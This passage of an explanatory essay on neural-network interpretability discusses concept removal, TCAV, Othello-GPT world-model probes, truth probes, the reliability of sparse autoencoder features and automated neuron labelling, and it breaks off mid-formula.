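They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction, so 45 parts of speech need only 45 directions. LEACE also removes one direction per label, and provably leaves no linear information about the property. Removing fine-grained parts of speech with mean projection lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random directions.

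So BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but far less than the original drop of 82 points suggested. With the better methods, the drop was 23 to 29 points.

Even a precise removal can take away more than the intended property. Parts of speech correlate with a word's position in the sentence, for example, so a probe for them may partly rely on position. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) includes a proof that removal based on a probe can fail. As a check, both teams gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its last layer. With mean projection, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties. This suggests that the missing labels were the main problem, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the recovered accuracy was higher than BERT's original 94%, so the retraining had taught the last layer something new.

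### Testing with concept vectors

Concept vectors let people ask about properties that they can illustrate more easily than define. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
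2. Train a linear probe to tell their activations apart at one layer. Its direction v, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate the gradient g of the zebra score with respect to the activation, and multiply it by v. The result, S = g·v, is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

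This share is the TCAV score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Like the gradient score of a pixel, S describes only very small changes. The TCAV score also doesn't depend on how large S is, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1, while one with a large positive effect on half of them scores 0.5.

Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test eliminated a high score for "dotted" on zebras. But with 500 runs, even a negligible difference can be highly significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the t-statistic is about 4.5.

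Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, both showed that all the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty people who saw saliency maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. However, TCAV had an advantage, since the researchers had already specified which two concepts to compare.

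### The examples decide which concept is tested

A concept vector separates one set of examples from another, but it may separate them by a property other than the one it is named for. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for stripes and one for grass. The striped examples all show animals on grassland and have activations of (1,1), while the random photographs have activations of (0,0). The concept vector, which points from the random photographs to the striped examples, is (0.71, 0.71). If the zebra score depends only on grass, its gradient is (0,1), and the dot product of the two, S, is 0.71 for every zebra. Because S is always positive, "stripes" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1, even though stripes have no effect on the zebra score.

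Repeating this with 500 sets of random photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the striped examples stay the same. Using photographs of empty grassland, at (0,1), as the comparison set would reveal it, since the direction becomes (1,0) and S becomes 0.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in real photographs. They made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of executives' suits and ties. They also describe a version of the method that compares stripes with dots and meshes instead of random photographs. This version tests instead whether the network responds more to stripes than to other textures.

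Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a vector entangled if it also separates examples of a second concept. They show that entanglement made the results for a network that diagnoses skin cancer uninterpretable, and that changing the negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. Some entanglement is expected, since concepts like brown hair and black hair are related. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense.

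They also found that a vector can depend on location. If the striped objects are always on the left of the picture, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Comparing a "left" vector with a "right" one can then test whether the network treats the two positions alike. Vectors for the same concept in different layers may also affect the output differently, so a score from one layer doesn't necessarily apply to the whole network.

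"The network is sensitive to stripes" is shorthand for a claim about two sets of photographs, one layer and very small changes to that layer's activations. Concept vectors can still be useful, and Nicolson and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Othello-GPT

A probe is more convincing when people can edit the representation it reads and predict the result. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a small language model called Othello-GPT, trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "D3, C5". It never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all its predictions were legal.

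Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. MLP probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so their low error depended on the network's training and not just on the probes' own computation.

The researchers then chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as holding a disc of the other colour. If the later layers use this record of the board, the network should predict moves that are legal on the edited board. Compared with that board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorised.

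The linear probes had failed because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes were then about 99% accurate in the later layers, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

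The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then c = m × t, where 1 is black and −1 is white. If the network stores m along a direction, a positive value along it means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so over a whole game the direction has no correlation with colour. To recover colour, a probe has to multiply m by t, which an MLP can do and a linear probe can't.

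A single edit can't show whether the direction represents "mine" or "black", because on black's turn, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" also changes it from black to white. The same direction works on both players' turns, which favours "mine". A realist needs this kind of evidence to choose between similar contents.

It is less certain whether the network represents the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello models a small amount of further training on new tasks to see how they generalised. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. A model trained to reconstruct the board could get squares wrong and still produce a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a model may contain a record of the board that researchers can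 read and edit, but not rely on that record when it learns something new. Still, it is a reason not to infer from the edits that the model has a general-purpose representation of the game.

### Probes for truth

A probe for the state of an Othello board can be checked against the actual board, square by square. It is harder to know what a probe for truth has found. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of truth probe, including one trained on statements that people had labelled true or false. Probes of this kind did well on statements like those in their training data, but often failed when the statements were negated.

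The other kind, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is 0 if one of them is 0. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes could satisfy the formula well and still identify true statements poorly. Properties other than truth can also satisfy it. For example, "most people would accept this" may hold for exactly one statement in each pair, even where most people are wrong.

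Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal*. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They found that activations vary roughly as

τ·g + τ·p·q

where g and q are two directions. On affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe trained only on these may learn g + q. If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, this probe's readings for true and false negated statements are the same, and it can only guess. If q is longer, the probe will tend to call true negated statements false. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe find g.

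But a direction that separates true from false isn't necessarily a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is usually right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: its verdicts on related statements fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
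- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its outputs.

Results from 2025 suggest that some probes partly meet these standards. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements could generalise to negations, other logical combinations and question answering. This supports accuracy and uniformity, but not every model had a consistent truth direction. More capable models tended to do better.

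The evidence on coherence is mixed. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues put other sentences before the statement being judged. The probes often responded to sentences that should have made no difference. But when the researchers moved the activation for a premise along the truth direction, the probe's reading for a statement that followed from the premise also changed. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, though they measured the effect on another internal reading rather than on the model's output.

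Accuracy is also an imperfect test of whether a probe detects a model's beliefs, because beliefs can be false. If a model has learned a common misconception, a probe that detects its beliefs should label the misconception as true, but a test against the facts would count that as an error. The informative test cases are therefore statements that the model consistently gets wrong. If the probe's labels match the facts on those statements, it has found something other than what the model acts on.

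## Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

A probe looks for a concept that people chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of directions from the activations alone, and people give the directions names like "negation" afterwards. If this list matched the units in which the network computes, feature 331 would be one of the Gemma model's own parts. Otherwise, it would be part of one of many possible ways to divide up the model's activations.

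### More concepts than dimensions

An activation made of n numbers has room for at most n directions all at right angles to each other. Many researchers think that networks represent more than n features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, an idea called superposition.

For example, a layer with two numbers could store three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), which has a value of 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the other two. A later layer that ignores negative values detects only the first concept, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which has a value of only 0.5 along each of their directions. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. Superposition would explain why many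 single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

If networks work like this, an activation x is a sum a₁f₁ + ... + aₘfₘ, where f₁ to fₘ are the network's directions, m is much larger than n, and most of the amounts a are zero. An SAE tries to find the directions. Its encoder turns x into a list of feature activities z₁, ..., zₘ, none of them negative, and its decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂ = z₁d₁ + ... + zₘdₘ (plus a constant). Training chooses the encoder and the directions d to minimise

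E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + ... + zₘ)]

where E is the average over many activations. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for activity, which pushes most of the z's to zero, and λ sets its size. Many newer designs limit the number of active features instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers from the language model Gemma-2-2B, and allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time.

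The formula has no term for whether later layers use a direction or whether people can understand it. Researchers hope that reconstructing activations with few features will produce directions with both properties.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The most ambitious realist claim about SAEs is that a network computes with a definite list of features, and that a good enough SAE recovers this list. The part about the network is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines three claims:

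- Linearity: the network stores every variable it computes with along a direction.
- Interpretability: each of these directions has a single meaning that a person could state.
- Completeness: once we knew all the directions and their meanings, nothing important about the computation would be left to explain.

Networks clearly store some variables along directions. The negation directions and Othello-GPT's "mine or yours" directions are examples. But no number of examples can show that networks store everything this way.

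A feature could also be linear without being interpretable. A network that works out an answer in stages might track how many it has completed. That count could lie along a direction and have a clear function but correspond to nothing in the text, so nobody would guess its meaning from the words where it is active. A meaningful concept also need not have a direction. The colour of a disc in Othello is easy to understand, but linear probes could hardly find it in Othello-GPT, because it is the product of two other variables.

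Completeness is the most doubtful of the three. The film classifier follows the rule that a review is positive if its praise outweighs its blame. It does this by adding up word scores, and no number inside it represents the rule. Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, and argued in the 1980s that not all of a system's knowledge can be written down inside it, because something must also be able to use what is written. A complete list of a network's features could therefore leave out much of its knowledge.

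It is also unclear how specific the entries on the list should be. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem to be single concepts, and nothing about dogs determines whether a network should have one feature for them, two, or one for every breed.

If an SAE doesn't find a definite list of units, the network may not have one, or the SAE may have missed it. Most experiments so far test the SAE rather than whether the network has such a list.

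### Would another SAE find the same features?

If SAE features are the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features even if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose reported that they do not. A feature that appears in only one SAE may still correspond to something in the network, but a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't tell which features would reappear in a second one.

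The list also depends on how many features the SAE has. A concept that has one feature in a smaller SAE may be spread over several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and others concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical" units, meaning one privileged set of basic parts. In related work from 2024, some of the same researchers trained an SAE on another SAE's directions and found that features that had looked basic could be broken down further.

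More training wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the wrong list can score better on the formula. Suppose a network stores "something is negated here" along a direction f₁ and "this word is 'not'" along a direction f₂, and that the two are at right angles and have length 1. Suppose also that every "not" in the data negates something. The activation is then f₁ at the word "never" and f₁ + f₂ at "not".

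An SAE with the directions f₁ and f₂ reconstructs both activations perfectly, and its total activity at "not" is 2. An SAE with the directions f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 also reconstructs both perfectly, but only its second feature is active at "not", with an activity of 1.41. This lowers the activity penalty, so training favors the second SAE over the one with the network's own directions. The second SAE's first feature looks like a negation feature because it is active at "never" and "no", but it is inactive at "not".

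Researchers call this failure absorption, because a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature should cover. Two SAEs might well learn the same set of features with this flaw, so stability across SAEs is not enough to show that the features belong to the network.

The same arithmetic favours features for combinations of concepts. If each review has one of ten genres and one of ten moods, a network could store them along 20 directions. An SAE with room for 100 features could instead give every pair of genre and mood its own feature, and would again need an activity of 1.41 per review instead of 2. In the extreme case, an SAE with a feature for every activation in its training data could reconstruct each one with a single active feature but would explain nothing.

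*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes another way a list can go wrong, called feature sharding. Two features have nearly the same decoder direction, so they add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, but their encoders make them active in different places. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature is active around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". In the texts Zhang and Wang examined, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The cosine similarity of their decoder directions was 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles.

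Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both made the model more likely to produce the same chosen word, by similar amounts, and their effects across the prompts had a similarity of 0.94. So we would count two features by the situations that activate them, but something closer to one by their effects on the rest of the network. Harding's conditions for representation require both information and use, so they don't determine which count is right.

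Zhang and Wang also evaluated more than 600 SAEs to see whether the most active features are the best ones. They ranked each SAE's features by their average share of the total activity. A language model then read a description of a feature and tried to order three texts by how active the feature was on each. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it. But the most active features were also more often near-copies of other features. These features matter most to anyone who uses an SAE to explain an output, because they account for the largest share of the SAE's activity.

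### Recovering a known list

With a real network, nobody knows the correct list. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and added together about 20 of them, in varying amounts, to produce each activation. They then trained SAEs of four designs, telling each one how many directions there were and how many were usually active. They compared two measures:

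- Explained variance, 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − average x‖², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activation.
- Recovery, the share of the true directions for which some SAE feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider fairly good, but they recovered almost none of the directions. One recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%.

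Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions more common than others, by a factor of up to about 20,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

TopK's success in the easy case shows that the activations contained enough information to determine the list. But the other designs reconstructed the activations reasonably well with a different list. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even when we know that right features exist.

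These numbers may not carry over to real networks. The artificial case is harder in that absent features get larger false readings. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, an absent feature typically gets a false reading of about 0.45 in size, compared with a true reading of about 1 for a present one. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the false reading would be about 0.26. But the artificial case is also easier, because its features are independent, whereas concepts in real texts tend to occur together. On a separate artificial benchmark with such correlations, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

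### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond when the neuroscientists analysed the scan without correcting for the thousands of places they had tested.

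In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge where that feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

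The SAEs were not simply finding patterns in noise. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input to a trained network with fresh noise at every word, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred. The descriptions then did little better than chance. A random network, by contrast, turns the word "not" into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that is correctly described as "active at the word 'not'". The activations carry this information even though the network has learned nothing about negation.

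Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's distribution of activity over different tokens. A feature that is active at only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active at four has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features there depend less on particular words, and stayed lower in random networks. High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, because it was also high in the control with noise. A feature that is active at many different words and still fits a description is better evidence.

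The result for language may not hold for other data. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Words in a text already correspond to concepts, but a list of chess moves doesn't contain a word for "fork", so a network has to compute such concepts from the moves.

A random network could also produce feature 331's activity at "not", but it can't translate, so it couldn't produce the flipped translations. Those require later layers that have learned to respond to the feature's direction.

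### SAEs that keep their random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same data:

- In the frozen decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder version, what each feature responds to is random, apart from a threshold, and the SAE learns the directions.
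- In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

If the usual measures detect whether an SAE has found meaningful features, an ordinary SAE should score far better than the restricted versions. Korznikov and colleagues report similar scores for the two, with the restricted versions at 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts where a feature is active from the feature's description. Sparse probing uses the one or five most relevant features to detect a property such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

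The summary takes its numbers from different versions. These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Measure | Ordinary | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
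| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on everything. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen version, which does worse at probing. Guessing gives 0.50 on the probing tasks, so the probing gaps are larger than they look. Across all the designs and models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

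The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its features have room to learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions, so the SAE can't match the network's directions exactly. But a feature that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.3, and it lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

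In the other two versions, only one half of the SAE is trained. If the decoder is frozen, the SAE can still learn to activate a feature only at, say, words of kindness, which makes the feature easy to describe. It can't learn this if the encoder is frozen, and only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7 on an interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5.

Editing is the weakest of these tests. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One restricted SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet scored 0.49 for editing. On that model and on a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, ordinary or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. These scores can't show that random parts are as good as learned ones, because no SAE edited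 well in either case.

A high score on these measures is still not evidence that an SAE's directions match the network's, because an SAE can get most of the usual scores without such a match. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs themselves. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE design.

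Their experiments also suggest why different runs produce different features. After 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, even though most of its feature directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training, the explained variance had risen only to 0.86. If an SAE can reconstruct activations well by making small adjustments to almost any large set of directions, a feature's final direction will depend on where it started.

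### Tests that trained SAEs pass

Some measures do separate trained SAEs from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied the image models CLIP and DINOv2 using photographs that people had labelled, for example with the colours and patterns of birds. For each label, they looked for the SAE features whose activity matched it best.

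They allowed up to three features to match a label together. Suppose 100 birds have spotted breasts, and one feature is active only on 50 of them and another only on the other 50. Each feature alone has an F1 score of 0.67 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but together they match the label perfectly if either one being active counts as a detection. Groups did consistently better than single features, which fits the idea that SAEs often split a concept across several features.

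Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. The features matched to that attribute should switch on or off with it. In trained SAEs they often did, but the score on this test dropped to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. The matching score also fell clearly in both cases, while some older measures hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

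These random comparisons are easier to beat than the restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, in which part of the SAE still learns, and the results may not carry over to language models. The tests also measure whether features match human labels. A network might have definite units that people have no words for, and its SAE would then fail the tests. A feature could also respond perfectly to spots even if the later layers didn't use it.

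On the birds, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better, but from an early point their features responded less reliably to the edited pictures. A larger list of features gives a researcher more chances to find one that happens to fit. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), which also studied image models, found that established measures of SAE interpretability don't correlate with one another. An SAE can have few active features and directions nearly at right angles to one another without having features that people understand.

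The salmon's problem, too many tests, has a statistical remedy. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 will pass even if none has any link. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to control the expected share of false discoveries. For each feature, it creates an artificial copy that is correlated with the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the sentiment labels. A linear classifier then receives the features and the copies together, and the score of feature j is

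Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight of the feature and β̃ⱼ is the weight of its copy. A feature without a real link is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 features, of which about 13 may be mistakes.

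Calling these features "real" is too strong, because the method shows only that they carry information about people's sentiment labels, not that Pythia uses them. The features of a partly random SAE might pass too. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features don't carry relevant signal, but some may have failed because the evidence is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The method's guarantee also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates their distribution with a bell curve, which fits poorly because feature activations are often exactly zero and never negative.

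### Planes and circles

A realist can make the claim about subspaces instead of individual features. Suppose one SAE has the feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The cosine similarity between a feature from the first and a feature from the second is never above 0.71, so a search for matches above 0.8 finds none. Yet both pairs span the same plane. The network may use that plane in a definite way even though neither pair of directions is special.

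This claim needs to be about small groups of features. The 73,728 directions of a large SAE will normally span all 2,304 dimensions, and so will 73,728 random directions, so finding that two whole SAEs span the same space would not support the claim. A realist has to say which features belong together and predict that other SAEs will contain a group that spans nearly the same plane.

Korznikov and colleagues doubt that the weaker claim is much easier to defend. They point out that people label and change SAE features one at a time, so features that made sense only in groups would undermine the main reason for using SAEs. They also found that when they probed with five features instead of one, ordinary SAEs still beat the best restricted version by only 3.0% to 7.9%. This is only partial evidence about subspaces, because each of the five features was chosen for its own link to a concept, and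 together they may not form a natural group.

Some concepts may not fit the picture of separate directions. Engels and others reported in 2024 that some language models store the days of the week as seven points round a circle, about 51° apart. A network could then work out "three days after Tuesday" by turning 154° round the circle. An SAE might learn seven features, one for each day, and all seven labels would be correct, but the list wouldn't show that Wednesday follows Tuesday. The order is in the angles between the directions, and the calculation uses the whole circle.

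When a continuous quantity such as the time of day is represented as a circle, the SAE has to divide the circle into pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how many features are available. If one feature is active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave a squared error of up to 0.15 on a circle of radius 1, and 32 directions leave at most 0.01. Adding features always improves the reconstruction, so no number of features is the right one. Splitting would then happen because the network's unit isn't a direction, rather than because the SAE was too large. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies of concepts that need more than one dimension, and a 2026 argument by Bhalla and others for studying curved "concept manifolds" instead of individual directions.

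### Who needs a unique list?

The failure of uniqueness is most serious for realists about individual features. When they claim that feature 331 represents negation, they are identifying a vehicle in the network, and it is doubtful that this vehicle exists if an equally good SAE has no such direction. They can instead defend only the features that recur across SAEs of different sizes and designs, but then they must check each feature and give up the claim that the whole list belongs to the network. Because of absorption, even a recurring feature may owe its shape to the SAE's training objective.

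A realist about subspaces can hold that two SAEs describe the same subspaces in different coordinates, like two maps of the same place with differently tilted grids. Failure to find the same small subspaces again would refute this position, as would evidence that the network's later layers respond to something else.

A deflationist cares more about what the model computes than about which features an SAE finds. For example, the formula v = s(1 − 2n) flips the sign of s when a negator applies to a word (n = 1). If an SAE has absorbed "not" into a separate feature, n might correspond to the sum of two features, one active at "not" and the other at "never" and "no". In another SAE, n might correspond to a single feature. Both descriptions can be true, and "negation" is a good label for n in both. Dennett's view of patterns also allows more than one description to be true.

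But the restricted SAEs matter to deflationists and instrumentalists too. A deflationist can't cite a high interpretability score as evidence that a feature has a causal role, since features with largely random directions can also score highly. And an instrumentalist, who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour, has no reason to train an ordinary SAE if a partly random one or a simpler method works as well.

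The evidence that feature 331 is one of the model's own units is stronger than for most features, because later layers demonstrably respond to it and random directions typically had no effect. A partly random SAE would be a harder comparison, since it also has tens of thousands of features to choose from. If one of those features flipped negation as reliably, the Gemma model would still have learned to handle negation, but there would be little reason to call feature 331 its unit for negation. The realist would have a much better case if several ordinary SAEs, trained from different starting points, all contained a direction close to feature 331 and the partly random ones contained nothing as effective.

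## Does a feature's verbal label describe it correctly?

Even if feature 331 is one of the Gemma model's own units, "negation" may be the wrong name for it. A person can check one label, but a large SAE has tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another test them.

### How a label gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

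1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activity at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activity at each token of some test texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. This is the label's score, and a perfect label gets 1.

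OpenAI's summary, also called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. A label can score poorly because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the neuron responds to several unrelated things and so has no short description.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could label well. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise the label's score. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. But the search optimizes directions to be easy to describe, so their high scores are not evidence that the model uses them.

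A more demanding score tests whether the label captures what matters to the rest of the model. The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activity) / (change with average activity)

The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than giving the neuron its average activity everywhere. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

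### What the top examples hide

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's top examples from one collection of text can suggest a convincing label that its top examples from other collections contradict. They ran BERT on sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each that most activated a neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets or bags.

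Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random selections. However, both also found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country are probably in the same village, but "north" doesn't mean that village, and the northernmost houses in another country will be in a different village.

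Some directions had a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

### Rare features and balanced samples

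SAE features are usually active on very few tokens, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Testers therefore often add texts that activate the feature, which can make a poor label look good.

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 1,000. Its label predicts activity on 90% of those tokens and on 2% of the rest. The label's recall is the share of active tokens that it predicts, here 90%. Its precision is the share of its predictions that are right:

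precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

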